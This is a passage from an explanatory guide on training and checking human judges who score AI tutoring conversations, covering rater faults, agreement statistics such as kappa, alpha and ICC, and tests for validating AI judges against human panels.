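Each volunteer first does a short screening task, such as scoring two conversations and giving reasons. In *A Gold Standard Methodology*, crowd workers re-marked a text that already had agreed answers, and needed 70% to continue. Zhang and colleagues also set a screening task, although all 27 of their maths teachers had more than three years' experience. Experience doesn't guarantee careful work. Scarlatos and colleagues advertised for qualified maths teachers or tutors, hired four people and discarded one person's data because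 the work was consistently poor.

The district should pay teachers for training as well as scoring, even if they fail the test. Zhang and colleagues paid $35 an hour at first, rising to $45. The district should also get each judge's informed consent.

The teachers then read the rubric with its anchors. One teacher's opinion isn't enough to set the right scores for the anchors and the practice conversations. A brief from the MET project (2018), a large American study of classroom observation, recommends that experts agree on both the score and the reason for it before anyone uses a recording for training. The reason matters because a teacher who gives the right score for the wrong reason will probably score the next conversation incorrectly.

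The district's teachers then practise scoring. In *I code or AI code* (2026), a study of classroom observation, observers had two days of training and then two rounds of practice on five samples each. They scored alone, got individual feedback and discussed their differences with the trainer. As in the pilot, the district's teachers should score before they discuss, or they may copy the most confident person. They can do all this online. *Standardisation methods, mark schemes and their impact on marking reliability* (2014) reviews several studies in which moving examiners' training online didn't appear to make their marking less accurate. If the discussion reveals a gap in a rule, the district should fix the rule, as it did after its pilot, before testing anyone on it.

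Each judge should have to reach the pass mark individually, on conversations that nobody has discussed. *EduIllustrate* (2026), an evaluation of AI-made explanations, required agreement among its 20 raters to exceed 0.60 on five practice items, but a group figure can be high even when one rater is poor. *Development and Evaluation of a Component Level Implementation Fidelity Rating System*, which concerns a parenting programme, describes a stricter test. Trainees had to score at least six recorded sessions and reach an average reliability above 0.70 with a lead rater, and one trainee never met that standard.

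A pass mark can also be too easy to reach. If the right answer is "no" for 16 of the 20 test items, a teacher who ticks "no" every time scores 80% without reading anything. The test therefore needs roughly as many "yes" items as "no" items for each criterion. It should also compare teachers with the agreed answers and not just with one another, because six teachers who all misread a rule the same way will agree perfectly. Tech & Learning's *Teacher Eval Report*, a summary of the MET project's lessons, also distinguishes accuracy from consistency.

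Once the real scoring starts, the district should include some conversations that each teacher has already scored. In *Validation of the modified Fresno Test*, two raters re-scored 22 randomly chosen tests after two weeks without seeing their earlier scores. If Mrs Hale reverses a quarter of her own answers on a criterion, the district can't attribute all her disagreements with Mr Brandt on that criterion to different views of teaching.

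Judges' standards can also drift as they work, so all the teachers should score a few more conversations with agreed answers halfway through. *The learner who does not learn* describes a way to hide such a check. Its educators scored 38 cases in two rounds several weeks apart. In the second round, the researchers replaced some of the tutor's plans and left others unchanged, without telling the educators which. If scores on the unchanged cases differ between rounds, the tutor can't be the cause.

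When a judge has drifted, the district should ask her to re-score everything she has scored since her last good check. It should also mix A's and B's conversations throughout the schedule. If every teacher scores A in the first week and B in the second, and they become stricter over time, B will look worse than it is.

### How judges' faults show in the data

The easiest fault to spot in a judge is scoring more harshly or leniently than the others. If Mrs Hale marks "new help" in 18 of 30 replies and the other teachers average 12 on the same replies, she is more lenient than they are on that criterion. If they scored different replies, hers may have contained more help.

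Halo is the tendency to let one impression affect the scores on every criterion. Suppose a tutor writes, "1/2 is 3/6 and 1/3 is 2/6, so the answer is 5/6." A judge should mark "yes" for new help and "no" for leaving the student something to do. A judge who thinks the tutor is good may mark "yes" for both. Her scores on different criteria then rise and fall together more than other judges' scores do on the same conversations. The district can include a few replies like this one in the pass test, because a judge can't score them correctly from a general impression.

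A halo effect is hard to rule out from average scores. In the arena, Gemini scored between 82.0% and 84.4% on all five of the rubric's principles, which range from keeping the student's mental load manageable to stimulating curiosity. It may have been equally good at all of them, but reviewers who liked it and marked everything high would have produced the same pattern. Individual reviewers' scores would be more informative, especially for conversations where the tutor did one thing well and another badly.

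Some judges give almost every conversation a middle score, such as 3 out of 5. Their scores vary much less than the other judges' and make A and B look more alike than they are. The conversations may really have been average, so the district should check how the other judges scored them before concluding that a judge is at fault. Yes-or-no criteria have no middle score, but a judge who is avoiding decisions may mark "n/a" too often or call too many match-ups a tie.

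Toward the end of a session, a tired judge spends less time on each conversation, writes shorter reasons and disagrees more with the agreed answers. The district should give each judge the conversations in a different random order. Otherwise, if the hardest ones come last for everyone, the disagreement they cause will look like fatigue.

It is harder to tell whether judges have guessed which tutor is which. The arena hid the models' names, but many comments on ChatGPT-4o mention its emojis, and a teacher who used ChatGPT every day could have recognised it from them. When the district asks its judges to guess the products at the end, it can compare the preferences of those who guessed correctly with everyone else's. A difference would suggest that recognising a product affected the judging but not prove it, because more careful readers might both guess better and judge differently. The comparison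 is more useful if the district asked beforehand which products each teacher already used. If B's regular users recognise B and prefer it much more often than other teachers do, the district should report the result with and without them.

### Does training make judges agree?

Training often helps judges use a rubric, but it doesn't reliably make them equally strict. In *Investigating the Impact of Rater Training on Rater Errors*, Sata and Karakaya (2022) randomly divided student teachers of English into two groups and gave one group four hours of training over four weeks. Both groups scored the same 39 essays before and after the training, which covered common faults and included practice in applying a shared standard. The final analysis included 22 trained judges and 23 untrained ones.

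| Judges showing the fault | Trained, before | Trained, after | Untrained, before | Untrained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too severe or too lenient | 17 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Bunching at the middle | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Halo | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Bunching fell most clearly, but well over half of the trained judges were still too severe or too lenient. The study left out 12 judges whose first scores were too erratic for its statistical model, so it doesn't show whether training helps the judges who most need it. Its main significance test compares how far each group's average severity shifted, which doesn't show whether the trained judges became more alike in severity.

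Much shorter training can teach people what a scale means. In *Grant Peer Review*, reviewers of research proposals who watched an 11-minute video chose the correct scale values 74% of the time, compared with 35% for those who hadn't, and they agreed more with one another.

Medical studies have been less encouraging. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* describes an experiment in which 21 physicians scored videos of 242 students. A 90-minute workshop did not measurably change their accuracy, and the physicians who attended it were stricter than the others. *Rater Training in Medical Education* describes an experiment with eight surgeons in which reliability was 0.71 with a training video and 0.80 without it.

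The results may be mixed partly because some judges agree more than others before training. The untrained surgeons were scoring a simple knot on a checklist, and already agreed so well that training could add little. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, raters scored teaching sessions by junior doctors, and their reliability rose from 0.04 to 0.64 after training. That study had no untrained group, so some of the rise could have come from practice. Still, judging a tutoring conversation is much more like judging a lesson than checking a knot, so the district's teachers probably have plenty of room to improve.

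Having judges practice on examples with known scores and then take a test seems a good use of the district's time. Attali (2016), in *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment*, had people with little or no experience score 20 essays, showing them the correct score after each one. The 14 who passed the test then scored much like 16 experienced raters. The test may have contributed as much to this result as the training, since it removed people who couldn't do the job. Davis (2014) found that after training, experienced teachers agreed more with each other and scored speech more accurately, but that further experience added little.

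The district probably doesn't need to write a personal report for every teacher. In a randomised trial, *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, reviewers who got individual reports agreed with each other no more than those who got a general report, although the individual reports were quite simple.

Repeating the training is also unlikely to correct a teacher's severity. *Tools for the trade*, a summary of research on exam marking, cites studies in which training made individual examiners more consistent, but one in which retraining didn't change how strict they were. This is another reason to have every teacher score both tutors equally often.

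### Teaching the judges what to like

Agreement can also rise because the judges have learned what the evaluator wants. Suppose every anchor for good teaching comes from a tutor that asks questions, as A does. If Mr Brandt learns from these anchors to mark worked examples down, passes the test and joins a panel that agrees A is better, the district's choice of anchors will have decided the result.

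Joe, Tocci and colleagues (2013) see a shared view of teaching as an advantage in *Foundations of Observation*, the MET project's guide for school districts, because without one a district may have as many ideas of good teaching as it has observers. They also warn that a district that adopts a published instrument adopts its developers' "lens", and say that only limited research supports their own recommendations. Their argument is strongest for a district that has openly chosen how it wants its teachers to teach. A district comparing two products with different teaching styles has more reason to keep its judges' views independent of its own.

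The arena has this problem too. The LearnLM team developed the rubric with outside specialists and based it on research, but the same team had also built LearnLM's teaching abilities into Gemini. A competitor with a different and equally good approach could lose marks for not teaching as Google thinks a tutor should.

An evaluator can give the judges less guidance. Zhang and colleagues gave their teachers only light definitions of scaffolding and of pushing students harder, because they wanted to see how differently the teachers would interpret them. *The learner who does not learn* gave its educators one neutral paragraph about the categories. As with other descriptive instructions, this makes it hard to tell differences of opinion from misunderstandings. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* proposes a bottom-up approach that starts from the raters instead of imposing the criteria on them.

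Experienced teachers may also know things that they can't put into a rule. Cho and colleagues had a language model write replies to students' mistakes using one of two guides. One guide was based on interviews in which expert tutors described their methods. A language model derived the other from tutoring conversations that included experts' replies. Replies based on the second guide scored about a quarter of a point higher out of ten, and the clearest gain was in how caring they were. An AI judge gave the scores, so the evidence is modest, but it is a reason to take a teacher seriously when she likes a reply that fails the rubric and can't fully explain why.

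The district should therefore train and test its judges only on the criteria about what the tutor did. Mr Brandt has to recognise when a reply contains new help, but he shouldn't have to prefer questions to explanations to join the panel. The district can also ask every teacher to choose between A and B in a few match-ups before training and again afterwards. If Mr Brandt switches from B to A, someone should ask him why. He may have noticed a fault in B that he had missed, or he may have worked out which tutor the trainer likes.

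## Measuring agreement between judges, human and automated

The district's teachers have now passed their test and started scoring. Before it compares A with B, the district should check how often two teachers give the same answer about the same reply. If they rarely do, the result could depend on which teacher read which conversation.

Suppose Mrs Hale and Mr Brandt read the same 100 replies and mark each one yes or no on the criterion "gives the final answer before the student has tried".

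| | Brandt: yes | Brandt: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hale: yes | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Hale: no | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Mrs Hale and Mr Brandt give the same answer for 40 + 30 = 70 replies, so their percent agreement is 70%. That figure is easy to understand, but two people who never read the replies would also agree some of the time. Mrs Hale says yes to 60% of the replies and Mr Brandt to 50%. If their answers were unrelated, they would both say yes to 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the replies and both say no to 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so chance would produce 50% agreement.

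Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.40$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. The two teachers agreed 20 percentage points more often than chance, out of a possible 50, so their kappa is 0.4.

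The table shows where the teachers disagreed, which the kappa of 0.40 doesn't, so both are worth reading. Of the 30 replies that split them, Mrs Hale said yes to 20 and Mr Brandt to 10. Mr Brandt may count typing "is it 2/5" as an attempt by the student, while Mrs Hale may not. The district can check by reading those 20 replies.

### When one answer is rare

For another criterion, "everything the tutor says about the maths is correct", the same teachers might both say yes to 85 replies and both say no to only 1. Mrs Hale alone says yes to 8, and Mr Brandt alone says yes to 6. Their agreement is now 86%, but their kappa is close to zero. Mrs Hale said yes 93 times and Mr Brandt 91 times, so chance agreement is 0.93 × 0.91 + 0.07 × 0.09, or 85.3%, and

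$$\kappa = \frac{0.860 - 0.853}{1 - 0.853} \approx 0.05$$

Agreement can rise by 16 points while kappa falls from 0.40 to 0.05 because two people who say yes more than 90% of the time will agree on most replies whether or not they read them carefully. Between them, the teachers thought 15 replies contained an error, and they agreed about only one of those. The district can't use their judgments to identify which replies are wrong, but their answers of 93% and 91% are close enough if it only wants to know whether most replies are right.

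Kappa is also unstable when one answer is rare. If the teachers had agreed that three more of the disputed replies were wrong, kappa would have risen from 0.05 to 0.36.

The simplest remedy is to report percent agreement, kappa and the four counts together. The district can also work out agreement separately for each answer. The two teachers gave 16 "no" answers between them, and only 2 of those matched, so agreement on "no" is 12.5%. Agreement on "yes" is 92%.

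These counts can change how reliable a published figure looks. Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, used a language model to label exchanges between undergraduates and a chatbot tutor, and had two people label 150 of them as a check. One label recorded whether the tutor had used an analogy, a comparison or an example. The two people agreed 97.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.74. But the published figures imply that both found one of these in only 6 exchanges and disagreed about another 4, so a few different answers would have changed the kappa a great deal.

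Another remedy is a different statistic, Kilem Gwet's AC1, which uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement as $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where π is the average share of "yes" answers. Gwet reasoned that judges guess only on hard cases, so their agreement on easy ones shouldn't be attributed to chance. AC1 is 0.41 for the teachers' first criterion, almost the same as kappa, but 0.84 for the second.

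AC1 can be high just because the judges share a habit, such as usually saying yes. Suppose both teachers ignored the replies and said yes at random, at the same rates of 93% and 91%. They would agree 85.3% of the time and their AC1 would be 0.83, nearly as high as before. AC1 is reasonable if there is good reason, apart from the statistic itself, to think the judges looked for errors and seldom found any. An evaluator who reports AC1 should also report kappa and the counts, and should be ready to explain the choice if AC1 appears only for the criteria where kappa was low.

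### Ordered labels, missing scores and numbers

Kappa counts all disagreements equally. That suits yes-or-no criteria, but it ignores the order of labels such as "no", "to some extent" and "yes". Weighted kappa counts a disagreement between "no" and "yes" more heavily than one between neighbouring labels. With the common quadratic weights, a gap of two steps counts four times as much as a gap of one.

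Suppose the teachers agree on 72 replies out of 100, both marking 20 "no", 20 "to some extent" and 32 "yes". If the other 28 are spread evenly over the four possible one-step disagreements, ordinary kappa is 0.58 and weighted kappa is 0.78. If all 28 are between "no" and "yes", split evenly between the teachers, ordinary kappa hardly changes, at 0.56, but weighted kappa falls to 0.29. The second set of scores would worry the district much more, and only weighted kappa clearly separates it from the first.

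Both kinds of kappa compare two judges who scored the same replies. The district has six teachers, and each will read only some of the conversations. Krippendorff's alpha allows for any number of judges and for missing scores:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between judges of the same item, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the scores were shuffled among the items. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement. For the first criterion, the teachers disagree on 30% of replies and would be expected to disagree on 49.7% if the scores were shuffled, so alpha is 1 − 0.300/0.497, or about 0.40. Alpha can also account for the distance between ranks or numbers. It has the same problem with rare answers as kappa, and for the second criterion both are 0.05.

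Numerical scores, such as ratings from 1 to 7, usually call for the intraclass correlation, or ICC. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the conversations:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{conversations}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{conversations}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judges}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The ICC has several versions. Suppose Mr Brandt gives five conversations 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and Mrs Hale gives them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. They put the conversations in the same order, and Mrs Hale is always two points more generous. An ordinary correlation is therefore 1, and so is the ICC that leaves out $\sigma^2_{\text{judges}}$ and measures only consistency. The version above, which measures absolute agreement, is 0.56 because it counts the two-point difference as disagreement. Consistency is enough if every teacher scores both tutors equally often, but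 the district needs absolute agreement if different teachers score different conversations. A paper should also state whether its ICC describes a single judge or the average of several, since averages are normally more reliable.

| Statistic | Data it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any labels | High by chance when one answer is common |
| Cohen's kappa | Two judges, the same items, labels with no order | Low and unstable when one answer is rare |
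| Weighted kappa | Two judges, the same items, ordered labels | Depends on the choice of weights |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of judges, missing scores, and labels, ranks or numbers | Low and unstable when one answer is rare |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores from two or more judges | Falls when the conversations are all of similar quality, and has versions that give different answers |

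For its yes-or-no criteria, the district should report alpha and percent agreement separately for each one.

### Where the thresholds came from

Researchers usually interpret a kappa such as 0.40 using labels from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who called values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". Landis and Koch didn't base these bands on any study of what goes wrong at each level of agreement. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary", but many papers quote the labels without that remark.

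Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, is usually cited for a stricter threshold of 0.80, but Jurenka and colleagues point out that he discusses this value without making a universal recommendation. The level of agreement needed depends on how the scores will be used. A company that withdraws a reply whenever one judge calls it harmful needs judges who agree about individual replies. A district that compares two tutors' average scores over many replies can tolerate more disagreement.

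The bands also suggest more precision than most studies have. With 100 replies, the teachers' kappa of 0.40 has an uncertainty range of roughly 0.2 to 0.6, so their true agreement could be either "fair" or "moderate". Reporting that range makes more sense than choosing one of the two labels.

### The first LearnLM study

Google's first study of LearnLM-Tutor, from 2024, is a good example of a comparison that went ahead despite low agreement between judges. The tutors are now obsolete, but few studies since have reported agreement in as much detail. Adults chose an educational video and talked about it with either LearnLM-Tutor or Gemini 1.0 prompted to act as a tutor. People with teaching expertise then judged the tutors' replies on nine criteria, using instructions that gave good and bad examples of each. For each criterion, they decided whether the tutor should meet it at that point in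 the conversation and, if so, whether it had.

Sixty-two people judged 992 of LearnLM-Tutor's replies, and 60 judged 1,093 of Gemini's. The results use the majority verdict on replies with at least three judges, which were only 57% of LearnLM-Tutor's and 60% of Gemini's. Across all criteria, alpha was 0.359 for LearnLM-Tutor and 0.325 for Gemini. Jurenka and colleagues defend these values as similar to those in an earlier study where people judged whether a chatbot had broken rules about harm. That comparison shows that low agreement is common in such work, but not that it is good enough.

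The values for the separate criteria are much more informative:

| Criterion | Alpha, LearnLM-Tutor | Alpha, Gemini 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes engagement | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Explains concepts | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Identifies successes | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Guides student | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Speaks encouragingly | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Identifies mistakes | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Inspires interest | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Identifies goal | 0.03 | −0.01 |
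| Monitors motivation | 0.02 | −0.04 |

On the last three criteria, the judges agreed about as often as they would have by chance. Three judges always produce a majority on a yes-or-no question, even when they answer at random, so the majority verdicts on those criteria provide almost no information about individual replies. The verdicts on identifying mistakes also cover only 24 replies from LearnLM-Tutor and 16 from Gemini.

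The tutors differed most clearly on promoting engagement, where LearnLM-Tutor did significantly better. The judges also agreed well on that criterion, so an overall alpha near 0.3 is a poor reason to dismiss the finding. But their agreement on engagement can't be used to defend a claim about motivation.

### What low agreement does to a comparison

An alpha of about 0.3 doesn't rule out a real difference between two tutors, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many replies. Suppose tutor A gives new help in 60% of its replies and tutor B in 40%, and each judge gets one reply in five wrong, at random. Two such judges would agree on 68% of replies, and their kappa would be about 0.36, close to the LearnLM figures. Each judge would credit A with new help in 56% of replies and B in 44%. The measured gap would be 12 points instead of the true 20, but it would still favour A. Taking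 the majority vote of three judges would raise it to about 16.

A gap of 12 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance with 1,000 separate replies from each tutor, but it could easily do so with 50. Low agreement therefore makes an evaluator more likely to miss a real difference. For example, Jurenka and colleagues found no significant difference in how encouragingly the tutors spoke. The tutors may have been alike, or the judges may have been too inconsistent to show a difference.

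The calculation fails if the mistakes aren't random. Suppose judges tend to see new help wherever a reply is long and friendly, and A is longer and friendlier than B. Their mistakes will then favour A, and adding more replies will only make the district more confident in the wrong answer. Alpha can't be used to detect this bias, and will even be higher if all the judges share it.

Low agreement can also mean that the judges hold different views of teaching. The district can check for this by calculating agreement for each pair of teachers. If Mrs Hale agrees closely with two colleagues and hardly at all with the other three, the panel has split into groups, and carelessness is a less likely explanation.

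### How agreement gets inflated

High agreement deserves the same scrutiny, because an evaluator can raise it without improving the judges. The most obvious way is to measure it after the judges have discussed their ratings. If Mrs Hale and Mr Brandt discuss the 30 replies they disagreed on and settle 24, their agreement goes from 70% to 94% and their kappa from 0.40 to about 0.88. The discussion may well have improved the labels. But the new kappa doesn't predict how often the two teachers would agree on the next hundred replies, so the district should report the figure from before they talked.

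Measuring agreement on the items that judges trained on has a similar effect, and EduFair-Bench's very high alphas have this weakness. Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026) avoided it in *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*. Two of the researchers sorted teachers' comments into seven types over four pilot rounds. In each round, they separately labelled a new random sample of 50 comments before discussing their differences and revising the rules. Their kappa in the last round was 0.774. This figure may be slightly high by chance, since they stopped once agreement was high enough and 50 comments is a small sample, but it does measure agreement on comments they hadn't yet discussed.

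Agreement with an AI judge can be inflated in the same ways. In *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) wanted to label more than 20,000 student messages to a chemistry tutor, along with the tutor's replies. Two people first labelled 166 messages separately and agreed 83% of the time. A language model then labelled 230 others, and the team revised the model's instructions until it agreed well with people. Finally, two people confirmed or replaced each of the model's labels, and the corrected labels became the standard. The model's average kappas against this standard were between 0.79 and 0.84 for three groups of labels.

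Those kappas are hard to interpret because the reference labels started as the model's own labels, which people then reviewed. Suppose a person labelling from scratch would disagree with the model on 30 messages in 100. If she sees the model's labels first and accepts half of those she would otherwise have disagreed with, she will differ on only 15. The model's instructions had also been revised to suit the same messages. The labels may still be good, but a fairer test would use new messages that people had labelled without seeing the model's answers.

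The choice of sample can also have a large effect on kappa. Sharmin and colleagues checked their labels on 100 exchanges picked at random and another 50 added to include more of the rare or ambiguous categories. They warn that the resulting figures don't represent the full data, though adding such exchanges is a sensible way to test whether judges can recognise something rare. Suppose a fault occurs in 5% of replies, and each of two judges independently spots 80% of the faults and wrongly flags 5% of the other replies. On a random sample, their kappa will be about 0.33 and their percent agreement 89%. On a sample in which half the replies have the fault, their kappa will be higher, at about 0.58, but their percent agreement will be lower, at 79%. An evaluator who enriches a sample should report the results for the random part separately.

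Easy criteria can also inflate agreement. If judges never see a rude reply, they will agree perfectly that the tutor was polite, and averaging that 100% with the figures for harder criteria makes the whole rubric look reliable. Pooling the answers to different criteria before calculating kappa can be even more misleading. If two judges independently tick one criterion at random for 95% of replies and another for 5%, their kappa is zero on each criterion. Pooling the answers raises it to 0.81, because both judges usually say yes to the first criterion and no to the second. A single figure for a whole rubric should come with the figures for each criterion.

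### Using the panel to test an AI judge

Companies and researchers often use an AI judge because it can read ten thousand conversations, too many for a panel of six teachers. Somebody still has to show that it scores as people would, and the usual evidence is its agreement with a human panel.

Agreement between an automated judge and people has to be checked separately for each criterion. In *Automating Pedagogical Evaluation of LLM-based Conversational Agents*, a small pilot, Pauzi, Dodman and Mavrikis compared an AI judge with twelve people who answered six yes-or-no questions about invented tutoring dialogues. The AI judge's average kappa with the people was about 0.97 on whether the tutor's tone was encouraging and 0.83 on whether the student would know what to do next. On whether the tutor had correctly recognised a mistake, the median kappa was only about 0.20.

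The low figure may not be entirely due to the AI judge. Only two of the twelve people had a background in education, and five weren't familiar with the Socratic method that the tutor was supposed to use. Pauzi and colleagues don't report how well the people agreed with one another about mistakes. If they hardly agreed, no AI judge could have agreed with most of them. The study also used only six dialogues, so a single different answer could move a kappa from 1 to 0.67.

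Agreement between human judges limits how closely an AI judge can be expected to agree with them. If the human judges get one reply in five wrong, as in the earlier example, an AI judge that made no mistakes would agree with any one of them only 80% of the time. Someone who saw only that figure might conclude that the AI judge was wrong about one reply in five, when the human judges made all the errors.

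An AI judge and a human expert also have to be measured against the same standard. Two of these people agree with each other 68% of the time, but either would agree with the majority of three other people about 74% of the time, because a majority makes fewer mistakes than an individual. Suppose a company reports that its AI judge matches the majority of its experts 74% of the time, while the experts match each other only 68% of the time. The AI judge is exactly as good as an expert, although the figures make it look better.

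### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether an AI judge represents the rest of a human panel as well as one of the panel's own members does. The test needs at least three people and between 50 and 100 items.

Suppose Mrs Hale, Mr Brandt and a third teacher, Ms Lund, have all scored the same 100 replies, and so has an AI judge. The district would take these steps:

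1. Leave out one teacher, say Mr Brandt. For each reply, check whether his answer or the AI judge's is closer to the answers of Mrs Hale and Ms Lund. A tie counts for both.
2. Add up the results. Say the AI judge is closer on 20 replies, Mr Brandt is closer on 12, and they tie on 68. The AI judge then does at least as well as he does on 88% of replies, and he does at least as well as it does on 80%.
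3. Take an allowance off the teacher's figure, because people cost more. With an allowance of 10 points, the question becomes whether 88% is significantly more than 70%. Here it is, although it wouldn't be significantly more than 80%.
4. Repeat this with Mrs Hale left out, then with Ms Lund left out, and correct for having run three tests.
5. If the AI judge wins against at least half of the teachers, it passes. With three teachers, it has to beat two.

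Whoever runs the test chooses the allowance, which has a large effect on the result. With enough replies, an AI judge that is slightly worse than every teacher will pass. That may be acceptable when there are ten thousand conversations to score, but a company that reports a pass should also report the allowance.

The test requires the same people to score all the items, but on many panels different people score different items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It needs at least three human scores for each item, from any raters. It repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human scores for each, swaps one of the three for the AI judge's score, and checks how much alpha changes. By default, the swap may increase disagreement by up to a tenth. If the teachers' alpha is 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60, so alpha may drop by 0.06 to 0.34. If their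 alpha is 0.80, it may drop only to 0.78. The AI judge passes if the drop is reliably smaller than the allowed amount.

Omar and colleagues ran this test on 18 language models with 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 cases, or 35%. Counting only each model's best prompt out of five raised the figure to 47%, but some of that rise may be luck, since each model had five tries. An evaluator can guard against this by choosing the prompt on one set of replies and running the test on another. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one rubric is weak evidence that the model would pass on another.

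About 100 items were often enough, which means 300 human scores for each criterion. Rare faults require more items. If 5% of replies contain false information, a random sample of 100 will include about five, and an AI judge could miss all five and still agree with the human judges on most replies.

More scores won't help if the human judges don't agree with each other. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that the judges share too little judgement for an AI judge to preserve. In the first LearnLM study, agreement on inspiring interest, identifying the student's goal and monitoring motivation fell well short of that level. A developer would have to rewrite those criteria before automating them.

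An AI judge that ignores a minority view can also pass either test. If Mrs Hale and Ms Lund share one view of teaching and Mr Brandt has another, an AI judge that copies Mrs Hale will beat Mr Brandt and roughly tie with the other two. Omar and colleagues warn about this and suggest running the test separately within each group. The district could do this if it had several teachers with each view.

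Even an AI judge that passes the test may be biased against one of the tutors. Suppose it gets 15% of replies wrong for both A and B, but its mistakes with A are all undeserved passes and its mistakes with B are all undeserved fails. The pass rates of two equally good tutors would then differ by 30 percentage points. The district should therefore have teachers score replies from both tutors and count the AI judge's undeserved passes and fails separately for each tutor. Almousa and colleagues did something similar. After their chosen model passed the test on 100 comments, they used another 400 to check that its labels led to the same conclusions as people's labels, which is the more useful check for a district choosing between two tutors.

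### When two AI judges agree

Some papers offer as evidence that two AI judges gave similar scores. *MMTutorBench*, the 2025 maths tutoring test, reports both this and agreement with human experts. Scores from its main AI judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, had a correlation of 0.725 with experts' scores and above 0.98 with those from another AI judge, Qwen3-30B. The correlation with experts is better evidence that the scores mean what they should, even though it is lower.

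The two figures measure different things. The 0.98 is a correlation between average scores for 12 tutors, each taken over hundreds of problems, so most of the random error in single replies has averaged out. The tutors also differed widely, from about 2.5 to 4.7 points out of 6, which makes it easy for two judges to put them in nearly the same order. And a correlation doesn't reflect how severe each judge is, so it would still be perfect if one judge gave every tutor exactly one point more than the other did.

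Two judges can also give similar totals while scoring individual criteria differently. For one tutor, MiMo-VL-7B-RL, o4-mini gave an average of 0.34 out of 1 for brevity and Qwen gave 0.59. For coherence, o4-mini gave 0.72 and Qwen gave 0.58. These and smaller differences nearly cancelled out, so the totals were 2.75 from o4-mini and 2.78 from Qwen.

Even if the two AI judges had agreed about every reply, both could have been wrong. Language models learn from similar text and may share a tendency to overrate fluent explanations. These two also applied the same rubrics. Gemini 2.5 Pro had drafted the criteria specific to each problem, which people then checked and corrected where necessary, and it also ranked first. It may have been the best tutor, but if the rubrics favoured its way of explaining things, both judges' scores would have been biased in the same way, and their agreement couldn't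 have revealed it.

The comparison with people is stronger evidence, and a later check on 100 new problems, two-thirds of them hard, gave a higher correlation of 0.89. An AI judge without the rubric reached only 0.45 on the same problems, so the rubric clearly helped. *MMTutorBench* doesn't report how well the experts' scores agreed with one another. The agreement above 90% that it does report was about which steps of a solution to include in the test. An AI judge at 0.725 is nearly as good as a second expert if two experts' scores typically correlate at 0.75, but a good deal worse if they correlate at 0.95.

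## How many judges and how many conversations

The district has six judges because six teachers volunteered and passed the test. Whether six is enough depends on what the district wants to find out and on three numbers that evaluators often confuse. *N* is the number of conversations or, in a comparison, the number of match-ups. *K* is the number of judgements each conversation or match-up gets. *J* is the number of judges on the panel.

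Suppose a company reports that it compared its tutor with a rival in 50 match-ups, with three judges for each. *N* is 50 and *K* is 3, which makes 150 judgements. But *J* could be 3, if the same three people read everything, or 30, if thirty people read five match-ups each. The company pays for the same amount of reading either way, but thirty people provide much better evidence about which tutor teachers prefer.

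### Scoring a single conversation

*K* matters most when someone needs a trustworthy score for one particular conversation. A developer may have to decide whether to withdraw a reply, for example, or the district may want agreed answers for its judges' test. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of an average of *K* judges' scores:

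$$R_K = \frac{K r}{1 + (K-1)\,r}$$

Here *r* is the reliability of one judge's scores, measured by the single-judge intraclass correlation. If *r* is 0.35, 35% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between conversations and 65% from the judges' errors. Averaging three judges' scores cuts the variation from error to a third, so the reliability becomes 0.35/(0.35 + 0.65/3), or 0.62.

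| Judges per conversation | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 0.81 |
| 17 | 0.90 |

If one judge's ratings have a reliability of 0.35, the average of seven judges' ratings has a reliability of 0.79, so reaching 0.80 takes eight judges. That starting value isn't especially pessimistic, since the judges in Google's first LearnLM study had an alpha of about 0.35 across all criteria.

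The formula can also estimate a single judge's reliability from that of a panel's average. In Cho and colleagues' study, the average ratings of six tutors had reliabilities of 0.82 for usefulness and about 0.6 for sounding human, so one tutor's ratings would have had reliabilities of about 0.43 and 0.20. Reaching 0.80 for sounding human would take 16 judges, and rewriting the criterion would probably be cheaper.

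All this assumes that the judges make their errors independently. The formula counts any bias they share as reliability.

### Comparing two tutors

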